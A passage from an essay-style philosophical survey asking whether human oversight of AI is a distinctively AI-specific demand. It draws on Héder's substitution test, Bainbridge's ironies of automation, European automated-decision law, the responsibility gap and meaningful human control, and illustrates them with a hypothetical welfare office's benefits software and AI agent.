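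Philosophers of technology have a wider version of this dispute. Sætra and Danaher have questioned the tendency to create a separate ethics for each type of technology, and others have replied that the worry is overstated. *To each technology its own ethics?* supports Sætra and Danaher, arguing that the ethics of technology is already a subsidiary branch of applied ethics, so a further branch for each technology is inappropriate. Héder is more lenient and would keep AI guidelines, but have them concentrate on what other fields can't supply.

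### Applying the test to oversight

Héder never applies the substitution to the EU's sentence on oversight, which mentions both human autonomy and other adverse effects. The four example systems give a clearer result than the boiler alone.

The part about adverse effects holds for the boiler. A caretaker who shuts off the burner because the water is far too hot may save someone from being scalded. The part about human autonomy is grammatical but pointless, because it is hard to see how a boiler would undermine anyone's capacity to govern her own life.

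Both parts hold for the benefits program, even though it is neither opaque nor very autonomous. A mistaken rule could upset the carer's plans, and an official with the power to correct the payment could prevent much of the damage. Both parts also hold for the fraud model and the AI agent. The sentence therefore applies to machines that help decide what happens to people, including plenty of software that few people would call AI, but not to machines that heat water.

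Héder's claim about methods is harder to defend when "autopilot" is the substitute. A basic autopilot measures how far an aircraft has strayed from its heading or altitude and corrects the difference. Engineers built such devices before there were digital computers. Oversight helps ensure that an autopilot doesn't cause adverse effects, and the different arrangements for oversight also apply. A pilot can monitor the autopilot and take over, or decide not to engage it in bad weather. Aviation researchers were discussing whether pilots were "in the loop" long before AI ethics guidelines existed, so guideline writers could have borrowed quite a lot from aviation.

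They could not have imported everything. A pilot can read from the altimeter that the aircraft is descending when it should be level, but the welfare office has no instrument that shows a suspension is wrongful, and the official may have to reconstruct what the agent did to find out. A more modest version of Héder's claim is that the methods need adapting and that some adaptations are difficult.

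More specific sentences give different results. In the table, X stands for the system, and a sentence holds if it makes sense and states a reasonable demand or expectation.

| Sentence | Water boiler | Autopilot | Benefits program | Fraud model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight helps to prevent adverse effects of X | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Oversight helps to ensure that X does not undermine the personal autonomy of those it affects | Pointless | Mostly pointless | Holds | Holds | Holds |
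| Developers should be able to explain results of X that follow from no rule a person wrote | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Holds | Holds |
| A person should be able to interrupt X between steps whose order X has chosen | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Holds |

The sentence about explanation comes closest to distinguishing AI from everything else, which supports Héder's view on transparency. No sentence about oversight comes as close, because the general ones also cover machines that are not AI, and the one about interrupting a series of steps excludes the fraud model, a standard example of AI.

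### Objections to the test and to Héder's conclusion

An obvious objection to the test is that its outcome depends on the substitute. Almost anything involving data, language or decisions about people will look special beside a boiler. The best reply is to try several substitutes, as Héder did with privacy. The test then identifies the widest class of things for which a sentence holds, which is roughly information systems for privacy and technology in general for harm. This makes the test more useful, but it doesn't support his conclusion about oversight, because the widest class there is at least as broad as automated systems.

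Whether a concern counts as specific to AI also depends on how abstractly it is worded. "X should not injure people" holds for boilers, bicycles and AI agents. "The pressure in X should not exceed the stated maximum" serves the same concern for safety but holds only for boilers. The choice of wording could make nearly any concern seem general or specific. Floridi and Cowls's short list may partly reflect this, since broad principles leave less room for novelty than detailed requirements.

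In Héder's defence, he applies the test to sentences that guideline writers published. If a sentence would apply equally well to a boiler, developers learn nothing about AI from it, whatever its writers had in mind. Héder can fairly criticise such a sentence, but the concern behind it may still be specific to AI, because a better writer might have found something specific to say. The test is therefore better at exposing empty guidance than at separating AI-specific concerns from general ones. Héder mostly uses it to expose empty guidance, but his question about what is unique to AI requires separating the concerns.

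A more direct objection starts from his concession that people should be able to oversee boilers too. If so, AI differs from other technology only in degree, and "AI-specific" seems the wrong description. He could reply that differences of degree often justify separate rules. Bicycles and lorries can both hurt people, but nobody thinks cyclists and lorry drivers need the same training. Similarly, an AI agent that can take hundreds of different actions may require forms of oversight that would be absurd for a thermostat, even if the two differ only in degree.

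This is a good reply, but it changes the conclusion, because Héder's argument then supports a rule about autonomous systems better than a rule about AI. If the reason for oversight is a system's degree of autonomy, the rule should depend on that degree, perhaps measured on an existing scale, and not on whether the system counts as AI. The chess program would fall below the threshold, while a driverless train might be above it even if it runs on hand-written rules.

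Héder's own point that stricter rules for AI reward relabelling leads to the same conclusion. Defenders of AI-specific rules can rightly answer that every legal boundary creates an incentive to stay on the easier side of it, and that lawmakers can improve a loose definition. But it also matters what a developer has to do to escape the rule. A supplier may be able to escape a rule that covers "AI" by describing the fraud model as statistical software, which gains the claimant nothing. If the rule instead covers any system that can suspend a payment without an official's confirmation, the supplier has to add the confirmation, which is roughly what the rule was for.

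### The double-standard charge

Transparency belongs on Héder's list more clearly than oversight does, but some philosophers doubt that the demand for it is fair. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers. Nobody can usefully inspect an official's brain while she decides a claim, and even an honest official can't fully explain her decision.

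Héder accepts that this is a double standard and defends it. He says we tolerate opacity in people because we have no choice, but we have far fewer limitations with machines, so we may demand more of them. This is a good reason to ask for transparency where developers can provide it. It is less convincing for models that are opaque from the beginning, where he thinks developers may be unable to comply. The comparison with people also affects oversight, because if an overseer's own reasons are partly hidden, putting her in charge of the AI agent adds a second opaque decision to the first. An office might still want her there to hear appeals or answer for the outcome, but those are different reasons from transparency.

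### Héder's later position

Héder (2024), in *Az MI etika új hullámai* ("The new waves of AI ethics"), expanded the article into a chapter of a Hungarian dissertation. He added the EU's AI Act as an eighth document, although he wrote the chapter before the Act was final. He still concludes that oversight is a purely AI-specific requirement. He corrected some of the confusion between "pass" and "fail", but not all of it. Where the article's test has a boiler, the chapter uses a Hungarian word that usually means a kettle, and he concedes that people should be able to oversee even that.

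Some of the additions are hard to reconcile with the old conclusion. Héder now traces the leading concerns in the guidelines, including oversight, much more to how people perceive AI than to how it is built. A few pages later, he repeats that the AI-specific concerns correspond to AI's unique features. Both could be true if people perceive those features accurately, but he doesn't argue that they do. He also treats it as self-evident that human oversight is mandatory for high-risk AI. This emphasizes risk, as the Commission did, and a system can be risky without being very autonomous.

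The proviso about the thermostat's "decision" has also drawn criticism. Z. Karvalics (2026), in *Opponensi vélemény*, a reviewer's report on the dissertation, objects that when a machine is involved, putting the word in quotation marks isn't enough, and one should specify in each case what "decision" means and what kind of authority people have handed over. The objection matters for the test because Héder gets his result on transparency partly by ruling out the thermostat in advance. The answer would differ between the welfare office's systems, since the fraud model supplies a number that an investigator may ignore, while the agent has the authority to stop a payment.

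The dissertation also gives a reason for oversight that the article lacked. Héder connects the tension of control with the responsibility gap, the idea that nobody may be responsible for harm an AI system causes, because the person wasn't in control and the machine can't bear responsibility. In his chapter on regulation, he says this gap calls for transparency and ways for people to intervene, and he counts these as AI-specific problems. In the next chapter, he says the dispute over the gap is ultimately about the structure of responsibility, not the characteristics of AI. If that is right, the gap can't show that oversight is specific to AI. An official who has to pay whatever a benefits program without AI calculates doesn't control the amount either, and that program can't bear responsibility any more than an AI system can.

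## The view that oversight is an old demand on automation

On the continuity view, people will want to oversee any machine that takes over a task while a person stays responsible for the result, and AI is only the latest example. An official who has to pay whatever a program calculates is in this position, which engineers were studying long before anyone wrote an AI ethics guideline. Autopilots, chemical plants and the computers that government offices have used since the 1960s support this view better than a comparison between AI and a water boiler.

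### Engineers on people and automatic machines

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that included a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. According to *Human Control over Automation*, by the legal scholar Koulu (2020), Fitts gave people the advantage in perception, judgement, improvisation and long-term memory, and machines the advantage in speed, power, computation and short-term memory. Engineers could use the list to decide which tasks to automate. Koulu adds that politics affected such decisions. Apollo's planners wanted astronauts to be visibly in control, partly to distinguish the programme from its supposedly over-automated Soviet rival.

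A list like this assigns each task to either the person or the computer, which doesn't help when they share a task. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, from a full set down to a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

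The AI agent in the welfare office would be at level 5 if an official had to confirm each suspension, and at level 7 if it suspended payments overnight and left a report for the morning. The scale contains no reference to AI, but it covers much of what guideline writers now discuss as having a human in or on the loop.

Engineers in the 1970s also had machines that carried out a series of steps unattended. In one experimental system, an operator could program a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut by turning it, pulling, measuring the resistance, and repeating until the nut came free. The operator could interrupt the arm with a stop button or take over by pulling the control stick. So the EU expert group's 2019 question about a stop button was an old one, although the arm's operator had chosen the order of the steps, unlike the official with an AI agent.

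By the early 1980s, supervising machines had become a recognisable job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of operators who had very high levels of responsibility and "very little to do".

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why such jobs tend to go badly. A psychologist in London, she wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect.

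Her argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them. Designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The designer also can't automate everything, so the operator keeps whatever is left, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. The operator mostly watches the automatic system and takes over if it goes wrong.

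Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet she is likely to take over when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal.

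The operator also needs to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, whereas someone responding to an alarm may have to act at once. The first people to supervise an automated plant could draw on years of running it by hand, experience that their successors lack.

Bainbridge also cites vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

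Bainbridge's next point applies even to an operator who never gets bored. If a designer can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more precisely. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree. Bainbridge concludes that the operator "has been given an impossible task".

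The official who confirms the AI agent's suspensions would recognize much of this. She used to investigate claims herself, but now she sees a claim only after the agent has investigated it. In ten years, the person doing her job may never have investigated one. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog post, similarly applies Bainbridge's observations to office workers who monitor AI agents.

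Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated plants, partly because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems without them. She thought shutdown should be automatic if it is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Operators could keep their skills by running the process by hand for a short time each shift, or by practising on a simulator. If a person has to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Some guideline writers now ask for much the same thing under the heading of transparency.

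Researchers kept returning to these problems. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persisted. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extended the idea to standard remedies such as training and procedures, which can also make a problem worse.

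This literature is strong evidence that the practical difficulties of oversight are older than the current guidelines and don't depend on machine learning. It is weaker evidence about the ethical demand for oversight. Although Bainbridge cared about safety, efficiency, and the operators' health and job satisfaction, her operators supervised chemical processes, not decisions about other people. Law has better precedents for overseeing such decisions.

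### Rules against decisions made only by machines

France passed a data protection act in 1978 after a public outcry over a plan to link government files. The act restricted the use of automated profiles in decisions about people. The EU adopted a similar rule in Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive and replaced it with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

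| Law | Decisions it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| French act, 1978 | Decisions that assess a person's behaviour using an automated profile of them | Courts may not base a decision on the profile; authorities and companies may not base one on the profile alone; people may learn and contest the information and reasoning used |
| EU directive, 1995, Article 15 | Decisions with legal or other significant effects, based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct | A right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, subject to conditions such as a chance to put one's point of view |
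| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, based solely on automated processing, including profiling | A similar right, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent; under the contract and consent exceptions, at least a right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision |

None of these laws mentioned artificial intelligence when it was first adopted. They apply when the result of a decision matters to someone and either no person took a real part in the decision or a profile had too much influence on it.

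The two older laws covered only machines that assessed what a person was like or how she behaved. They probably would not have covered the benefits program, which adds up allowances, but a score for a claimant's honesty is close to what their drafters had in mind. Legal concern about something like the fraud model therefore predates the model. The GDPR also covers automated decisions that involve no profiling, and a wrong benefit calculation certainly has legal effects.

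The word "solely" could have made the European rule easy to avoid, since an office could hire someone to approve everything. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, reports that the EU's data protection advisers anticipated this. Their guidelines say that token involvement is not enough and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rule might therefore still apply to the office if its investigator nearly always followed the fraud model's scores.

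The exceptions weaken the protection where a welfare claimant might need it most. National law can authorise automated benefit decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list human intervention as a minimum safeguard in that case. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) still treats human intervention as a required safeguard, based on a recital in the regulation's explanatory preamble.

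These laws show that lawmakers wanted a person involved in some automated decisions decades before the EU expert group met. But they don't cover everything that guideline writers now mean by oversight. They apply only to decisions that use personal data, and they mostly give rights to the affected person. They don't require anyone to monitor an autopilot or a driverless train, so they support the continuity view well for welfare decisions but poorly for machines that move. The Commission likewise reported in 2020 that existing law in many sectors didn't specifically cover human oversight.

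### The dispute over computer ethics

In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers disagreed about whether computers raised ethical problems of their own. James Moor argued in 1985 that computers are special because they are "logically malleable", meaning that people can make them do almost anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and logical operations connecting them. As a result, people keep finding new uses that no policy covers, and sometimes they lack clear concepts for describing what is at stake. Moor also warned that computers perform calculations too complex for people to inspect, even when people understand the program. This early version of the worry about opacity applied to ordinary programs.

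In 1996, Walter Maner went further, arguing that some problems would not exist without computers and have no satisfactory analogy elsewhere. One of his examples was a hospital system that counted days from the start of 1900 and failed in September 1989, when the count exceeded the largest number it could store. Deborah Johnson, who wrote the first major textbook in the field, instead described such cases as new species of familiar moral problems. One could say, on her view, that the hospital system failed in a new way but raised familiar questions about who should have tested it and who owed the patients a backup.

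This distinction between a new problem and a new form of an old one is useful for oversight. Suppose the fraud model gives high scores to honest claimants from one poor district. An investigator with a grudge against the district could have treated them just as badly. If the same reasons explain why both are wrong, the problem is an old one in a new form. It would be new only if those reasons failed to explain what was wrong, or if we needed a value we had never applied to people or older machines.

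An old problem in a new form can still require new rules. Retraining a model involves different work and different people from retraining an investigator. So Moor can be right that policies are missing even if Johnson is right that the moral problems are old. The continuity view is then compatible with Héder's claim that AI needs new methods of oversight, but not with his claim that oversight is a requirement specific to AI.

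In 2002, Herman Tavani identified a gap in the argument that computers raise unique ethical issues. Computers may have unique features, and they may raise ethical issues, but it doesn't follow that the issues are unique. The argument that AI systems' unusual autonomy creates an AI-specific need for oversight has the same gap. To close it, one would have to show that this autonomy changes the reasons for oversight, not just how often those reasons apply or how hard they are to act on.

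Stahl (2021), in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, later compared the two fields and found that their topics were largely the same, including privacy, security and the effects on society. Concern about handing over judgement also appeared early. When digital computers were new, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about machines' growing independence from people. In 1985, the editor of a special journal issue called the replacement of humans by computers, particularly in tasks requiring judgement, the central issue of computer ethics.

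Stahl found bigger differences in how people responded. Writers on AI rely more on law and on lists of principles, a method familiar from medical ethics. They have also received far more attention from legislators. Computer ethicists put more hope in turning programming into a profession with its own ethical codes. Stahl concludes that AI ethics is to a significant degree a continuation of computer ethics, though he accepts that one can reasonably separate the two.

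Stahl's comparison is a literature review that uses broad topics, which make continuity easy to find. "Privacy", for example, covers both a stolen paper file and a model that infers someone's illness from her shopping. But Stahl also argues, without relying on these labels, that ethical issues arise when people use a technology in a particular setting, so a field named after the technology may date quickly. The term "computer ethics" became less useful once every phone and car contained a computer, and he expected something similar to happen to AI.

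### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known recent case for continuity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI, like electricity, will change society only as fast as organisations and institutions can adapt, even if AI methods improve quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that engineers have many ways to control AI besides giving a model the right goals or having a person approve everything it does. These include monitoring, audits, fail-safes, and the security practice of giving a program only the access it needs. In the welfare office, the AI agent might be allowed to read the tax register but not to suspend more than twenty payments a day. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, including specifying what it should do, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand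 to tending machines. They also think companies have commercial reasons to avoid deploying AI they can't control, though they don't think the market makes regulation unnecessary.

The argument about techniques is persuasive because it doesn't depend on one attentive person catching every mistake, and because it takes into account human factors research, including the evidence that people are bad at monitoring. The argument about commercial incentives is less convincing for public services. A customer whose bank wrongly freezes her account can switch banks, but the carer can't take her claim to another welfare office.

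In a follow-up later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that by "normal" they didn't mean unimportant or predictable, as some critics had thought, and that general-purpose technologies have often had large effects that nobody foresaw. They also wrote an essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, to find out where they agreed. Both sides accepted that AI with fully human-level abilities would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim of continuity with earlier technologies is therefore partly a forecast about what AI systems will be able to do and how quickly people will rely on them, so later systems could prove it wrong. Later systems couldn't prove Bainbridge's argument wrong in this way, because the weaknesses she describes are mostly those of the person watching.

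### Koulu on the missing history

Koulu's *Human Control over Automation* examines whether three EU documents draw on the long history of such control: the Commission's 2018 AI strategy, the expert group's 2019 guidelines, and a Commission communication from 2019. Koulu uses a method from policy analysis that works backwards from a proposed solution, in this case human oversight, to the problem it implies. She asks what AI would have to be like for oversight to be the answer.

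She found that the strategy emphasises a lack of trust and accountability, while the guidelines emphasise a threat to personal autonomy. She thinks both portray AI as an independent agent that people must restrain. Part of her evidence is the grammar of these texts, in which AI systems analyse their environment, take actions and need data, while the developers who choose the methods and the managers who buy the systems hardly appear. The texts also describe the person in control only abstractly, without discussing what expertise an overseer needs, when to intervene, or whether people are good at the job.

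Koulu concludes that the documents present AI as new and separate from earlier automation, and so overlook the lessons learned when organisations introduced computers from the 1960s to the 1980s. In her view, they also return to the sharp division between people and machines in Fitts's list. Bainbridge had already found that approach insufficient because it ignored how to combine people with computers and how to keep operators skilled and motivated.

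The omissions she identifies are real, but the grammatical evidence is weaker. Engineers write that a boiler heats water without thinking of it as an agent, and "AI systems require data" may be the same shorthand. The three documents also come from one institution within about a year, and the communication repeats the expert group's passage on oversight almost word for word. The strategy does draw on history when it compares AI with the steam engine and electricity, but that comparison is about how far AI will transform society and doesn't cover how officials should supervise a machine.

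In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, Koulu argues that lawmakers like human oversight, despite its known limits, because it is easy to add and verify. Institutions already make decisions through people, so adding a person to an automated process requires little reorganisation, and computer records can prove that someone completed the required step. Koulu warns that oversight could therefore become a value in itself, an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone. Five years later, an article on Verfassungsblog raised the same concern about the AI Act and argued that overseers would need almost superhuman abilities to do what the Act requires.

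Koulu supports this warning with research on earlier computerisation. In a 1974 study of computers in American public administration, Kenneth Laudon found that results depended on who set the objectives. Projects tended to focus on saving money and tighter control of staff when a central authority set the objectives, and on improving the organisation's own work when the organisation using the computers set them. Koulu also argues that automation moves decisions from caseworkers to the people who design the system. An official who confirms the AI agent's suspensions may then be overseeing choices that someone else made months earlier, such as how large a discrepancy in reported income counts as suspicious.

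This is also a problem for the continuity view. If the history of automation shows that an overseer can easily become a formality, then the fact that the demand for oversight is old does not justify meeting it in the same way again.

### Machines that nobody can fully specify

The older methods of oversight mostly depended on a designer being able to describe in advance what the machine should do. In a 1957 speech to test pilots, which Koulu quotes, Richard Horner said that removing the man from a system's operation required describing that operation carefully before it started. In Bainbridge's account, the operator is left with the tasks that the designer "cannot think how to automate", while the computer makes the decisions that someone has been able to specify. The operator can also check the machine against the specification. Bainbridge suggests displaying target values next to the actual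 ones, so that the operator can see when a vessel's temperature has left the permitted range.

The best reply to the continuity view is that machine learning weakens this assumption. The developers of the fraud model automated the recognition of suspicious claims without being able to write down what makes a claim suspicious. In Fitts's terms, a machine has taken over a task that calls for judgement, and there is no target value to display beside the carer's score. An investigator can find out that the carer is honest, and statistics can show that the model is wrong too often, but there is no written rule that the model broke in her case. An official who finds an error in the benefits program can usually identify the rule it broke.

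Those who see oversight as an old demand can answer that specifications were never complete. Bainbridge lists designers' errors among the main causes of trouble and recognised that operators could often judge only whether a result was acceptable. When most programs still ran on hand-written rules, Moor already worried about calculations that nobody could follow. Lenders were also using statistical credit scores, with weights drawn from data about past borrowers, long before the current guidelines.

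These precedents make the change look more gradual, but it is still a real change. Bainbridge advised that a computer should decide by methods a person can follow. A designer of rule-based software can follow this advice by accepting some inefficiency. For the fraud model, following it might mean using a much simpler model or not automating the task at all.

The reply also supports a different boundary from Héder's. The fraud model has little system autonomy, yet nobody can check its scores against a rule. A driverless train that runs on hand-written rules can have much more system autonomy, and an engineer can still compare its behaviour with its designers' specification.

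## The view that oversight is owed to people, whatever the technology

When the welfare office stops the carer's payment, she wants to pay her rent and have somebody at the office listen to her. She probably doesn't care whether an engineer could have compared the machine's behaviour with a specification. Some arguments for oversight start from her position. They depend on what the office is deciding and about whom, so they apply equally to a trained model, a hand-written program and a clerk with a rulebook.

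### The dignity argument

An early official example is the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. The European Commission (2018) announced on the day it was published that the Commission's own AI guidelines would build on it.

The group puts "autonomous" in quotation marks when describing machines. It defines autonomy as people's capacity to choose their own norms and goals, so it calls applying the word to an artefact "somewhat of a misnomer". It mentions the growing independence of machines as a reason to think about these questions now, but it bases the need for human intervention on human dignity. In its view, we may automate the production of goods, but we may not manage people as we manage objects or data, even if technology made it possible.

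Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have dignity, which rests on their capacity to set their own standards and goals. Objects and data do not.
2. To manage a person as one manages an object violates her dignity.
3. A decision about a person manages her as an object if no human being can intervene or take part in it.
4. So human beings must be able to intervene and take part in decisions about people.

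The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. The group doesn't state it in this form but needs something like it. Suppose that every April the benefits program raises all payments by a rate that parliament has set. No official intervenes, yet few claimants would feel treated as objects. If parliament's choice of the rate counted as human involvement, so would people's writing of the rule that wrongly cuts the carer's payment, and she would have no grounds for complaint. The group also insists that people must determine which values technology serves, but a parliament and a human in command could do that without anyone opening the carer's file.

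The suspension differs from the April increase because it depends on a judgement about her in particular, for example that she has moved or is hiding income, and she may know something that shows the judgement is wrong. A more defensible premise is that a decision treats people as objects if it seriously harms them because of supposed facts about them, and they have no chance to give their side to somebody who can understand it and act on it. This premise supports giving her a hearing before the suspension or soon afterwards.

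One could still ask why the listener has to be human, since the AI agent reads the carer's letters and sometimes changes its assessment. The group thinks that only humans have autonomy in the ethical sense, which typically involves self-awareness and acting on reasons and values, so it would presumably deny that the agent listens to her in the way that matters. Its argument therefore does depend on a claim about what machines lack, though not on how independently they act.

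"Dignity" is also a vague word, as Loi, Gießler and colleagues (2019) argue in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, in which the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and several Swiss researchers respond to the draft EU guidelines. The draft used the word to cover people's physical and moral integrity, their sense of identity and the satisfaction of their essential needs, and the response suggests listing these separately. At the welfare office, the effect of human review on dignity depends on which meaning is used. If dignity includes essential needs, a payment that arrives on Friday because nobody had to approve it may serve the carer's dignity better than one that waits for an official. If dignity means that the state shouldn't sort people into types, having an official review the fraud model's scores doesn't remove the offence, because the office has still scored the carer.

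### The responsibility gap

The European group also argues that people cannot shift responsibility onto a machine. If the machine can't be responsible, then either some person is or nobody is. The group uses "responsibility" broadly, to cover the duty to explain oneself, liability for damage, and praise and blame.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that increasingly nobody would be responsible for what machines do. He holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. With ordinary machines, he thinks, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns while it operates disrupts this division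 of responsibility. In one example, a lift in an office tower adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own parameters since it left the factory and that nobody could have predicted the delay.

Matthias contrasts such machines with rule-based systems, whose stored knowledge people can inspect and correct. The benefits program is rule-based. The official who uses it can't change the amount, but somebody wrote the mistaken rule and somebody can correct it. The responsibility gap is therefore closer to an AI-specific concern than the dignity argument is. The claim that someone should answer to the carer applies whatever the technology, but the technology affects how hard it is to find a person who fairly can.

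The problem seems worse when the machine can kill. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. The designers built it to choose for itself, the commander didn't control its choice, and nobody can punish a machine. In a passage that Danaher (2017) quotes in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Sparrow conceded that an army could insist on holding the commanding officer responsible. Officers would then sometimes take the whole blame for actions they had no control over. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

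So a responsibility gap can be a reason to oversee a machine, to ban it, or to share the cost of the harm it causes. Matthias notes that society already does the last of these, through taxes and insurance, when an accident is nobody's fault. The welfare office could repay the carer from public funds without looking for someone to blame. That would cover her rent, but nobody would have admitted to wronging her.

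Matthias considers human checking and dismisses it. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If every such machine could have an expert to check it, he says, nobody would need the machine. That is true in his example but not in every workplace. The AI agent might investigate thousands of claims in a month and recommend suspending forty payments. An official could review those forty properly, and the office would still save most of the work.

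Philosophers also dispute whether these gaps exist. Some think that harm from AI usually has too many responsible people, not too few. In the carer's case, these could include the supplier, the manager who bought the agent and the official who let it run overnight. If each of them refers the carer to the next, she may find it hard to tell this apart from no one being responsible.

### Meaningful human control

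The weapons debate also produced a demand for a particular quality of oversight, called "meaningful human control". *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits the British organisation Article 36 with making the term prominent. From 2013, Article 36 circulated papers calling for such control over individual attacks. Supporters of the idea argued that it was wrong to let machines use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to doesn't provide enough of it. Many states liked the idea, partly because it didn't require them to define autonomy or AI.

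The vagueness that made agreement easy remains. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the term still has no universally accepted definition and that international humanitarian law has not incorporated it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who was also the rapporteur for the European group's statement, tried to make the idea precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone who acts under brainwashing does not meet the second requirement. They applied the theory to machines and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, "tracking" and "tracing".

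A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. A record of correct results isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore means asking what the system would do if the morally relevant facts were different and everything else looked the same.

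Suppose the AI agent suspends a payment because a claimant's letters now come from another address. The office makes such suspensions because people who have moved away may no longer be entitled to the money. If the agent would also have suspended the payment had the claimant only gone into hospital, it is responding to a change of address rather than to a move, and it fails the condition even when it happens to be right.

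The office may be able to fix this without building a more capable agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane. Similarly, the office could keep the agent away from any claim that involves illness or disability.

The definition doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track. They could be those of the official, the head of the office or the legislators who wrote the entitlement rules. If the head of the office wants to save money and sets the agent to suspend anyone who is a day late with a form, the agent may respond perfectly to her reasons. The claimants would have somebody to blame, but they would still be without their money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it serves bad ends, as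 when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises the further difficulty that reasons sometimes favour neither option, even though the options aren't equally good, as when someone has to choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Officials may face smaller versions of this choice when a document is missing. They could stop the payment to protect public money or wait two more weeks to protect the claimant, and the reasons may not settle which is better. Even a system that tracked every relevant reason would need some way to choose, and one could argue that a person who is prepared to stand by the choice should then make it.

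Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the agent often misreads hospital addresses, but assume an official will catch the mistakes. The official knows that she is responsible for suspensions, but assumes the supplier has tested the agent. Each meets only one of the two requirements, so nobody is in control, even though the office has a human in the loop.

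Naming a responsible official doesn't help by itself. Kozlovski discusses a hiring manager called Herbert who rejects an applicant because an opaque but accredited system recommended it. Herbert doesn't know that the system is biased against Black women. He makes the final decision, but he is only passing on the system's recommendation and can't explain why it ranked her low. It would be unfair to blame him for discrimination he had no way of seeing. An official who confirms the AI agent's suspensions without access to the evidence is in much the same position, and the carer learns little by talking to that official.

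Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control a system from far away and long beforehand, without approving each action, if she understood the system well enough when she decided to use it and its behaviour stays within what she foresaw. This may not be enough for the carer. A manager who carefully chose the agent in January can be responsible for a suspension in June without having heard the carer's explanation.

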